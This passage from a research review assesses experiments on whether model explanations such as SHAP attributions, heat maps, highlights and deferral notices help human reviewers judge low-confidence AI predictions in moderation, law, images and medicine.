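If explanations help by filling gaps in reviewers' own judgments, a designer could measure those gaps first. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to do this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. SHAP normally divides a prediction among the input features. Their version divides up the value that the prediction adds to people's own judgments, using guesses collected from other people beforehand. A feature scores highly if the model gets something useful from it that people usually don't.

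In the experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One of the two models could use all six features, so it knew something that participants couldn't work out for themselves. This table shows how much that model's help reduced their average percentage error:

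| Shown with the prediction | Reduction in error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| Ordinary SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP, with highlights on what people miss | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Ordinary SHAP was no better than giving no explanation, while the highlights added about one percentage point. When the model could use only the four features that participants understood, the reduction with highlights was 5.31 points.

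This is the best evidence here for the second premise, but the researchers created the gap themselves by disguising two features, and they call the result a proof of concept. A moderation team would have to use comments with known correct answers to find out what its moderators overlook, and also check whether they overlook the same things in doubtful comments as in ordinary ones.

### Does the explanation have to verify the answer?

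*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a stricter condition, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a way out. Checking this from scratch could take a long time, but if the model draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The model can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because people can catch its mistakes quickly and solve only those mazes themselves.

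Highlighted text sometimes works the same way. If a model says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can check the answer at a glance. In another of their examples, a model calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the critic later calls the film terrible. The praise is real, but a reader has to finish the review to find out whether the answer is right.

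Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and check whether people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the prediction and its confidence were enough to produce the gain. The 21 tasks with no gain include detecting toxic comments with the help of text highlights.

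The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Their standard for success is also demanding, since people in the hotel task would have had to beat a model that was right 87% of the time. On a queue where the model is right 55% of the time, beating it is easy, and an explanation could improve decisions without meeting such a high standard.

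Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can be useful through its connections with the prediction and the input, even if it doesn't let the reviewer verify the answer. Suppose an attribution shows that the score for a comment depends almost entirely on "pathetic", and the moderator knows from experience that the classifier often misjudges that word. She can't tell from the attribution whether this comment breaks the rules, but if she gives the prediction less weight in all such cases, she will make fewer mistakes over a month.

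The reply is sound in principle, and the two sides are closer than they seem, because Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can help by exposing a serious flaw in the model's reasoning. But the reanalysis gives the reply little support. The heatmap raised accuracy in a task where it couldn't verify anything, but random shading did nearly as well, so the result is not a convincing counterexample to Fok and Weld's view.

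Whether a highlight helps a moderator verify a prediction depends on the text it leads her to. If the site allows harsh words about an argument but not about a person, highlighting "pathetic" doesn't help her decide whether the comment is allowed, but highlighting "excuse for an argument" shows that the target is acceptable. In a long complaint, a highlight on one explicit threat could let her confirm a violation in seconds. But no highlight can confirm that a long text contains no threat, so she would still have to read it. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

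*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the full source text, retrieved passages and a language model's explanations as aids for people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. The explanations allowed quick checks but encouraged inappropriate reliance, and participants were less likely to detect errors.

### When the theorem does not apply

The proof assumes that the reviewer can see everything the explanation is based on. Participants in the 2019 experiment couldn't, because the researchers hid the text, so any fragment could give them new information. This also happens in ordinary work when a model uses more data than the screen shows. A fraud model might use hundreds of details about a customer's account, and an attribution that lists "five cards used today" gives the analyst a fact she didn't have. The benefit then comes from seeing more of the input, and a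 plain list of the same facts might help as much. A fair test would give that list to a comparison group.

The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that add facts the input doesn't determine, such as a customer's reply to a phone call. Many other additions would tell a real reviewer something new, even though the ideal reviewer wouldn't need them. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model has been in similar cases. In the hotel data, for example, the word "Chicago" counts towards "fake", possibly because people who invent a stay give fewer specific details, such as the street. A reader probably wouldn't guess this, but could use a note that the classifier is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

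Zhu and colleagues found that new information made a difference for written justifications too. They measured how well justifications helped other language models tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did wording that matched the model's confidence. For maths, it helped to compare the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which exposed inconsistencies. For factual questions, it helped to add the results of an outside fact-check.

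A reviewer may also have information that the model lacks, such as that "pathetic excuse" is a running joke between two regular users of the site. The theorem still holds, because an ideal reviewer would combine that information with the comment without needing the attribution. But a real moderator might not think of the joke until she sees from the attribution that the score depends on those two words.

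### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An explanation can leave a real reviewer with a false belief, even though it can't make an ideal reviewer worse off. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, 200 people judged statements about models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Most of them knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation and, for each type, judged one statement about something the explanation contained and one about something it left open. The right answer to the second was "cannot infer".

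One explanation was a bar chart of each biomarker's overall importance to the model. About 68% of participants correctly judged the statement about its contents. But many also gave definite answers to statements about direction, such as the claim that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, although the chart showed only how much each biomarker mattered. Across all the explanations, participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, though it was the right answer for four.

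People who misread the bar chart in this way were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing. People were also most likely to over-interpret the explanations they understood best. Xuan and colleagues used simple models whose workings they could explain exactly, so poor attribution methods can't have caused these errors.

Lai and Tan's heatmap left out the same information. The shade of blue showed the size of a word's weight but not which class the word supported. A reader could easily take every dark word under the heading "deceptive" as a sign of deception, even though some of them counted towards "genuine".

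Showing evidence and counter-evidence in different colours would prevent that mistake, but others would still be possible. A moderator who sees that "pathetic" adds 1.3 to the score might conclude that the site's policy forbids the word, when the number measures only how the word affects the classifier's output. She might then take down a comment she had been about to leave up.

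## Experiments with attributions on low-confidence predictions

Few experiments on attributions use only low-confidence predictions. More often, researchers test a mixture and report the low-confidence ones as a subset, so the most relevant figures are based on small numbers of answers.

### Loan and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, singled out cases in which a model was both wrong and unsure. They reanalysed two experiments, one in which 146 people approved or rejected loan applications and another in which 96 people screened job candidates. Everyone saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw feature attributions, and the rest saw if-then rules or a summary of how the model behaves in general.

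The reanalysis left out people who had seen no explanation, so it compares attributions only with another kind of explanation and can't show whether either is better than the prediction and its confidence alone. Low confidence meant a probability below 0.55 for job candidates and the lowest quarter of the model's confidence scores for loans.

Attributions helped when the model was right. The fitted coefficients, based on 1,066 decisions, imply that people followed 59% of the model's correct low-confidence answers when shown attributions, compared with 49% when shown the rules or summaries.

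The 133 decisions where the model was wrong and unsure gave a split result. Attributions reduced copying among people who enjoy effortful thinking less and increased it among those who enjoy it more. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. Cau and Spano give percentages for both groups, but these don't match the baseline for hiring in their own regression:

| Wrong, unsure answers that people copied | With rules or a summary | With attributions |
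|---|---|---|
| Less analytical people, as published | 28% | 11% |
| More analytical people, as published | 17% | 24% |
| Less analytical people, calculated for hiring | 81% | 62% |
| More analytical people, calculated for hiring | 67% | 80% |

The published percentages probably describe loans, although the paper doesn't specify the task. If copying starts at 28% instead of 81%, the same coefficients give 13% for less analytical people with attributions, and a rise from 16% to 27% for more analytical people. These results are close to the published figures. The effects have the same direction in both tasks only because the regression fits one pattern to all the data.

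The 133 decisions leave only about 33 for each combination of trait and explanation. The difference between the two kinds of people was barely significant (p = 0.041), and its 95% interval runs from almost no difference to a 25-fold difference in odds. Among less analytical people alone, the drop in copying was not significant. Each of the 146 loan participants should also have seen two wrong, low-confidence predictions, which makes 292 decisions before counting any from hiring, but the analysis includes only 133. Cau and Spano describe the groups as the "tails" of the trait, so they may have dropped people with middling scores, and a different cut-off could change the result.

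If the effects are real, attributions would help less analytical reviewers and leave more analytical ones with roughly the same accuracy as before. On a queue where the model is right 55% of the time, reviewers would gain about 5 points of accuracy by making better use of its right answers, assuming this gain is the same for everyone. Less analytical people would gain about 8 more points by copying fewer errors, while more analytical people would lose between 3 and 6 by copying more of them. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people engage more deeply with the attribution and end up rationalising the model's answer, but they did not test this.

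### Legal claims checked against contracts

For *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues recruited people with degrees in law or administration who work in legal roles. Each had up to seven minutes to read a non-disclosure agreement and decide whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The researchers also trained Flan-T5-3B, a 2022 language model, further for this task. It mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test claims (11.3%).

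The first of their two studies covered all cases, not only doubtful ones. Between 35 and 40 people took part in each condition, and each person judged up to six claims. They could reveal the model's answer and its confidence after a delay, and then made a first decision. In one condition, they then saw the most important words of the contract highlighted and decided again. In another, they saw three influential training examples instead. The fairest comparison is with people who got the same feedback on their decisions but no explanation.

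| Share of correct final decisions | No explanation | Highlighted words | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| When the model was wrong | 26.9% | 14.8% | 15.4% |

If the results are taken at face value, the highlights made people slightly better at following the model's correct answers and much worse at correcting its wrong ones. This would raise accuracy by about 1 point on the model's ordinary mix of cases, but lower it by about 4 points on a queue where the model is right 55% of the time.

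The second row is based on very few cases, however. Given the model's error rate, each condition contained roughly 27 wrong predictions, so the fall is probably from seven corrected errors to four. A condition with neither explanations nor feedback scored 14.3%, about the same as the condition with highlights. The stronger finding is that people working with the model under time pressure scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone in every condition.

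The second study is closer to explanation-assisted review, because people decided only the cases that a system would ideally defer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues first tried to build that system by giving language models the contract, the claim and Flan-T5's answer, and asking them to spot the wrong answers. They also tested whether adding the attribution scores helped, since an attribution that exposes bad reasoning should be as useful to software as to a person.

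| Deferral model | Errors caught without highlights | Errors caught with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on examples of right and wrong answers | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, shown 30 examples | 17.5% | 15.0% |

The highlights helped neither Llama 2 nor GPT-4o, but the losses were small. Of the about 40 wrong predictions in the test set of 371, Llama 2 caught two fewer with highlights and GPT-4o one fewer. The best system, a version of GPT-3.5 trained without highlights, caught 30% of the errors. All three models are now well behind the best available, and a current model might make better use of the same attribution scores.

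The researchers found no correlation between Flan-T5's confidence and its accuracy, even after temperature scaling, so they left confidence out of the deferral test. On this task, using a confidence threshold to choose which predictions to send to a lawyer would have been little better than choosing at random.

Because they had no working deferral system, the researchers selected cases they knew the model had got wrong and warned participants that its answers were probably mistaken. Twenty-three people saw highlighted words and 20 saw highlighted training examples, and together they made 73 judgments. Nobody reviewed these cases without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

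The study does show how hard such cases are to score. Participants' F1 was only 34.2%, although someone who ignored the contract and guessed between the two labels the model had rejected would be right about half the time. The score was low partly because the official labels were unreliable. One of the researchers rechecked 29 cases and sided with the participant against the official label in 11 of them. With the new labels, participants' F1 on those 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The second figure is too high, since the recheck could change a label only in the participant's favour, but the recheck still suggests that a good share of the model's apparent errors were errors in the dataset.

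Participants rated the explanations as slightly to moderately influential. Their comments suggest that highlights mostly helped them find the relevant clause. The model had often located that clause but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Help finding the clause is useful in a long contract, though the researchers point out that highlighting words shared by the claim and the contract might work equally well.

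Good deferral could save reviewers a lot of time. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that reviewing only the model's errors would take 14 hours, compared with 123 hours for the whole test set. In practice, review would take more than 14 hours because a real system would also defer some correct predictions.

### Heat maps on photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a larger study with images. They asked 320 members of the public to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, an older image network. Half saw pictures from ImageNet, a collection of mostly familiar objects and animals, and half saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label, the model's confidence and some sample pictures of the predicted class. On each task, one group saw only this information, and each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation.

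The experiment covered all levels of confidence and included images that the researchers had altered to fool the network. It also had a separate set of unaltered images with confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, half of which the network had labelled correctly. The table shows people's accuracy on that set. Extremal perturbation finds the smallest regions that keep the network's score high. The "main object" map comes from separate software that picks out whatever stands out in a picture, and the map contains no information about ResNet-34.

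| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6% | 52.4% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 75.2% | 58.1% | 84.0% | 34.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 71.0% | 51.7% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| Main object | 72.1% | 56.2% | 70.2% | 40.8% |
| Three similar training images | 71.1% | 50.0% | 76.9% | 24.6% |

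Grad-CAM did best in both tasks. Each figure is based on only about 200 answers, so its 5.7-point lead on dogs is only a little over one standard error. Most of that lead came from people accepting more of the right labels, and they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. The map of the main object gained 3.8 points even though it contains no information about the network, which is a good reason not to attribute Grad-CAM's gain to what it shows about the network's reasoning.

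Over all the images, scores with Grad-CAM were almost the same as with no explanation (72.6% against 72.4% on ImageNet, and 60.6% against 61.7% on dogs). Extremal perturbation scored 73.9% on ImageNet, not significantly different from the scores of the other heat maps, but only 56.7% on dogs, significantly worse than no explanation. On unaltered images, both attribution methods raised acceptance of the network's labels. For dogs, acceptance rose from 66.7% without an explanation to 69.1% with Grad-CAM and 73.3% with extremal perturbation.

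Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how accurate people would be if the images came in their natural proportions, with a much larger share of easy ones. On ImageNet, heat maps then raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. Much of this benefit comes from confident, correct labels, of which people accepted 92% without an explanation and 98% with Grad-CAM. A test on ordinary images would therefore show a clear benefit, even though the same maps made little measurable difference on images with confidence near 0.5. On dog images, even in natural proportions, people with heat maps did worse than a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5.

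The researchers' examples suggest why the maps help viewers catch so few errors. A heat map usually covers the main object whether the label is right or wrong. On a dog, it covers a broad region of the body without showing which feature separates one breed from another. A viewer who doesn't know the breeds learns only that the network based its prediction on the dog.

Here too, some official labels were doubtful, including about 63% of those for the ImageNet images near 0.5 that people with similar-image explanations misjudged. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) describes one way this affects results. In one example, a network answered "lemon" for a picture officially labelled "pot pie", and the explanation highlighted lemon pulp. On ambiguous errors like this, people rated the correctness of the network's answer 3.04 on average when they saw a similar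 training image with the decisive part highlighted, compared with 2.83 without the highlighting. The evidence is weak because the researchers picked out these items after seeing the ratings, and the difference appeared in one set of images. It is also unclear whether the highlighting misled anyone, because the network had found something that was really in the picture.

### Matching patches on birds

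*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) provides the clearest case of an explanation that helped people reject wrong answers. The experiment covered all levels of confidence, with 300 right and 300 wrong predictions for each classifier and task. About 60 people in each group accepted or rejected labels for everyday objects or for 200 species of birds.

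One group saw only the label and confidence from ResNet-50, a standard image network, which gives a baseline for review without explanations. On everyday objects with a confidence below 0.45, people correctly accepted or rejected the prediction in 84.6% of 455 trials. The prediction was wrong in 408 of these trials, so rejecting every one would have scored higher, at 89.7%.

That comparison is unfair to the reviewers because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with as many wrong predictions as right ones. Only 10% of the low-confidence predictions in the sample were right. The accuracy figures for the full dataset imply that about 37% would be right in ordinary use, so rejecting everything would be correct only 63% of the time. If reviewers accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the sample, they would do better than that, provided they had accepted at least six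 of the 47 right low-confidence predictions. They almost certainly did, since they accepted about 92% of right predictions across all levels of confidence. Human review was therefore probably worthwhile on these images even without explanations.

To test explanations, the researchers built two classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Each classifier first finds 50 training images that resemble the new one overall, then reranks them using the five best-matching pairs of patches. It predicts the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of these training images, with boxes linking each patch to its counterpart. For example, a box on a bird's head may link to the head of a bird in the training set. The boxes are attributions faithful to the ranking step, because the classifier computes its ranking from those patches.

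Other groups saw the same training images from the same classifiers without the boxes, so the comparison isolates the effect of the boxes. The table shows accuracy on predictions with a confidence below 0.45:

| Classifier and task | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, birds | 47.7% | 58.7% |
| Second classifier, birds | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| First classifier, everyday objects | 81.5% | 82.6% |
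| Second classifier, everyday objects | 79.2% | 77.4% |

Most of the low-confidence predictions in the sample were wrong, so people could score better just by rejecting more of everything. This may explain the large gain on birds, where acceptance of labels fell by about 11 points with the boxes, almost exactly the size of the gain.

The full set of bird predictions is a better test, because half of them were right. With the boxes, people rejected 50% and 53% of the wrong predictions for the two classifiers, up from 35% and 39%. They also accepted fewer of the right ones, 85% and 86%, down from 93%. Acceptance fell by about 15 points for wrong predictions and 7 or 8 for right ones, so people had become better at telling them apart as well as more suspicious. Overall accuracy rose significantly for both classifiers, by 3.5 and 4 points.

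If those changes held at every level of confidence, the boxes would raise accuracy by 2 to 3 points on a queue where the classifier is right 55% of the time, but lower it by 6 or 7 points on confident predictions that are right 95% of the time. This is the opposite of the usual pattern with persuasive explanations, so a site could benefit from showing the boxes only on its doubtful cases.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that people lost confidence in an answer when boxes landed on uninformative background. In one of their examples, two classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All three people who saw boxes rejected the answer, while all four who saw a simpler classifier's similar images, without boxes, accepted it. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, but they also give a counterexample. When the network labeled a tow truck a cab, everyone who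 saw no explanation rejected the label, but half of those who saw matching images, with or without boxes, accepted it.

### Toxic comments

The experiment closest to the moderator's work is in Carton, Mei and Resnick's *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020). The researchers divided 480 people into six equal groups and gave each person 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants predicted how many people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four bands that ranged from a small minority to a large majority. The researchers chose the comments so that the model predicted the right band for half of them. They did not select for low confidence, but the model was about as unreliable as it would be on a queue of low-confidence predictions.

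The model was even less reliable than planned. The original labels came from as few as ten raters per comment, so the researchers collected new ratings from 54 people for each one. Judged against these better labels, the model was right only 37.5% of the time.

| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
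| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction, all toxic passages highlighted | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction, one passage highlighted | 52.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction, toxic keywords highlighted | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

The prediction alone raised agreement by 10 points without improving accuracy. Highlights changed neither figure. Carton and colleagues designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

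Highlighting all toxic passages cut review time by almost two seconds per comment, or 16%, compared with showing the prediction alone. This is useful for a team with thousands of comments to review if accuracy stays the same. However, people may have saved the time by reading less. When they saw highlights without a prediction, they missed significantly more toxic comments than people who saw neither (35.3% versus 27.6%), and raised fewer false alarms. The highlighter usually left a comment unmarked if it found nothing toxic, and readers may have taken the lack of highlights as a sign that the comment was fine.

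A more recent analysis of toxicity detection suggests that the problem isn't confined to older models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined SHAP scores for harmless comments that a classifier had flagged. Sometimes the scores put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. The paper did not test readers, but a moderator would probably have noticed the swear word without help.

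### Fraud analysts and document matching

Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment with three fraud analysts is one of the few in which the model was uncertain about every case under review. The researchers ran it with Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on the study, report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that none of the three attribution methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's score alone. The methods were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which follows a purchase through a decision tree and scores each feature by how much it shifts the prediction along the way.

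Three analysts were too few to settle the question, so a follow-up with Feedzai replaced them with software. The researchers trained models to predict fraud from the details of a purchase, the fraud score and the explanation. If a model given the explanation does no better than one without it, the explanation probably adds little usable information to the rest of the screen. The results agreed with the analysts', as one would expect from Guo, Ustun and Hullman's theorem. But such software can't detect a benefit that depends on human inattention, such as drawing a tired analyst's attention to a suspicious address.

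Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on document matching, a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to suitable reviewers. The experiment did not single out low-confidence cases. Participants read a short summary and picked the matching document from a few candidates. Highlights from standard explanation methods made most of the participants who saw them feel better informed, but this group did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's scores. In one case, SHAP did not visibly highlight the detail that identified the right article, which was that river levels were rising.

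The researchers' own highlighter marked passages in each candidate that resembled the summary, without using the model's reasoning. People who used it did better than those who saw only the model's scores and those who saw standard explanations. Although the two kinds of highlight look the same on the screen, only the researchers' highlights were designed to help answer the reader's question.

### Why some highlights help and others don't

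The contract and image experiments report results separately for right and wrong predictions, so one table can show the effects from both. Each figure is the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they also saw the attribution. The last column combines the two changes for a queue where the model is right 55% of the time. The objects and dogs rows include only predictions with confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, while the contracts and birds rows include all cases.

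| Task and attribution | Model right | Model wrong | Doubtful queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, highlighted words | +2.8 | −12.1 | −3.9 |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | +1.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Objects, extremal perturbation | −4.7 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | +10.0 | +1.9 | +6.3 |
| Dogs, extremal perturbation | +5.7 | −10.6 | −1.6 |
| Birds, boxes from the first classifier | −7.9 | +15.0 | +2.4 |
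| Birds, boxes from the second classifier | −6.7 | +14.7 | +2.9 |

The largest combined gain, Grad-CAM on dogs, is also one of the least certain, and it comes mostly from people accepting more correct labels. The bird boxes are the only attribution here that clearly helped people catch errors. Unlike a heat map, they can make a bad match visible, as when a box lands on a branch. They also put a part of the bird beside the same part of a known species, so someone who has never heard of an olive-sided flycatcher can still compare the two beaks. The same boxes made no significant difference on everyday objects, such as tow trucks, that people already recognize.

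In studies of text, whether explanations help similarly depends on what readers already know. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list eight earlier experiments on decisions about text, and explanations helped in four of them. Three of the eight used attributions, which helped in the two experiments on fake hotel reviews but not in the one that included opinions of books and beer. The other two experiments where explanations helped used passages of evidence that people had extracted by hand.

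*BiasX* (2023) tested a different kind of help with moderation with more than 450 people. Its explanations stated in plain words which stereotype a post implied, and they helped people detect subtly toxic posts. Readers can easily miss an implied stereotype, so an explanation may tell them more than a highlight on an insult they can already see. Other participants saw either no explanation or only the name of the group that a post targeted. Nobody saw highlighted words, so the experiment doesn't show that plain-language explanations work better than highlights.

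Unreliable labels may also hide some benefits. In a two-class task where 20% of the official answers are wrong at random, a true gain of 5 points in accuracy would appear as a gain of 3, and an experiment would need nearly three times as many answers to detect it. The rechecks of contracts, photographs and Wikipedia comments all found disputed or changed labels, and such disputes are most likely in doubtful cases. A null result on a low-confidence queue is therefore more convincing if experts have first relabelled the cases without seeing the model's or the participants' answers.

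## How being told that the model is unsure affects reviewers

When the moderator receives a comment that the model was unsure about, her screen usually shows the comment, an attribution, the class that the model predicted, and a notice that the model was unsure. The notice and the predicted class can each change her decision whatever the attribution contains, so a fair test of an explanation has to separate their effects from the explanation's own.

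### Four messages about the same images

Bondi and colleagues measured both effects on the wildlife-camera images that their system deferred. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 images contained an animal. For a quarter of the images, people saw no message about the model. For the rest, they saw a line of text with the model's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, or both. Different participants saw the same image with different messages. Participants didn't know that the model had deferred on all 80 images. Its predictions were correct for exactly half of them.

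| People's accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column can be calculated from the published averages. Overall, telling reviewers that the model was unsure raised their accuracy by 3 points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by about 2.4 points. Both effects were statistically significant.

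Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they didn't record how long people took. People may also have relaxed on images without a notice, assuming they were easy for the model. In that case, the notice would help less in a queue where every case has one.

The prediction lowered people's accuracy mostly on images that the model got wrong. When people saw the prediction without the notice that the model had deferred, they were right about only 41.9% of these images, worse than guessing. They averaged 50.6% with the other three messages, one of which combined the prediction with the notice. Telling people that the model had deferred therefore seems to have prevented much of the drop in accuracy.

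### Why the prediction did more harm than good

When people were not told that the model was unsure, seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points where the model was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 where it was right. Bondi and colleagues explain that the same images are hard for both people and the model. On images the model got right, people without any message were already right about 66% of the time, so there were few answers left for the prediction to correct. On images it got wrong, people were close to guessing, and about half of their answers disagreed with the model. Seeing the prediction also raised agreement with the model more when people had little confidence in their own answers (11.6 points) than when they had more (4.5 points).

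The figures imply that people weren't much more gullible about wrong predictions than about right ones. The prediction won over about 15% of the answers that would have disagreed with it when it was right, and about 17% when it was wrong. Suppose it wins over the same share $k$ in both cases. If $h$ is people's accuracy without the prediction and $a$ is the model's accuracy on the same queue, then

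$$\text{accuracy with the prediction shown} = (1-k)\,h + k\,a$$

Seeing the model's prediction moves people's accuracy towards the model's, which helps only if the model is more accurate than they are on that queue. This would be true even if people and the model found different images hard. When both find the same images hard, the results are worse mainly because people are left unsure, which increases $k$.

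In the experiment, $h$ was 58.4% and $a$ was 50%, so following the model tended to lower accuracy. Across all the deferred images in the test data, the model was right 57.7% of the time. With that proportion of correct predictions, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points. The model was also right in nine of the ten practice examples, which may have made people too ready to follow it. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

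A newer experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, had low confidence. The questions ranged from reading long texts to detecting deception. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly, and people working without it answered 28.4% correctly. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%.

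People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. They mostly improved by adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors, and they ended up barely more accurate than the model alone. Xu and colleagues had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

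Low confidence is a poor rule for deciding when to show a prediction. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) used existing records of people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. The researchers simulated showing the prediction only on the most uncertain emails, and varied the share from 10% to 90%. No share did better than hiding every prediction.

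A better policy estimated how much seeing the prediction would reduce people's error rate on each email, and showed predictions where the expected benefit was greatest. This raised accuracy to about 81% when the policy could show predictions on up to 30% of emails. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the information will help.

A different kind of help worked better on noisy photographs. People saw a set of likely labels instead of a single prediction, and showing the set for every photograph raised their accuracy from about 77% to 85%.

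### When the model withholds some answers and shows others

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that a deferral notice can also do harm. They gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) can cause this condition alone or together, so the clinicians decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

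All 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In those six cases, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for each of the three diseases. The other 134 saw some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so they could study reactions to deferral without depending on a particular method of detecting errors. Only about 10% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers decisions about the diseases those predictions were about.

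| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Accuracy did not differ significantly between deferral and no AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

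One possible reason is that clinicians took a missing score to mean "no disease". The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in the deferral group to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. But people can select the right statement and still treat a missing score as a low one when reviewing a case. Availability bias is another possibility, because a disease with a score on the screen comes to mind more easily as the cause.

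The "no disease" reading doesn't fit all the results. If clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat diseases without a score, unnecessary treatments should have fallen below the 40% seen without AI. They were 41%, which suggests that clinicians became worse at telling which patients needed treatment. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, as the 95% interval for that 41% runs from 19% to 68%. Clinicians also always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the missed treatments.

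Clinicians' previous experience with decision-support tools may matter too. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the model deferred among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Perhaps experienced users had learned not to draw conclusions from a missing score. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group contained more men, more older people and more physicians. The survey question also asked about decision-support tools in general, which include simple alerts that don't use AI.

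### Why the two experiments differ

When Bondi and colleagues hid the prediction, people saw no other output from the model, so they could learn from the notice only that the image was hard. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw the notice beside scores for other diseases and could compare the missing prediction with those scores. This difference may explain why deferral helped in Bondi and colleagues' experiment but led to missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

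The measurements also differ. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy, without separating missed animals from animals reported where there were none, so their notice could have shifted people from one kind of mistake to the other without changing the reported accuracy.

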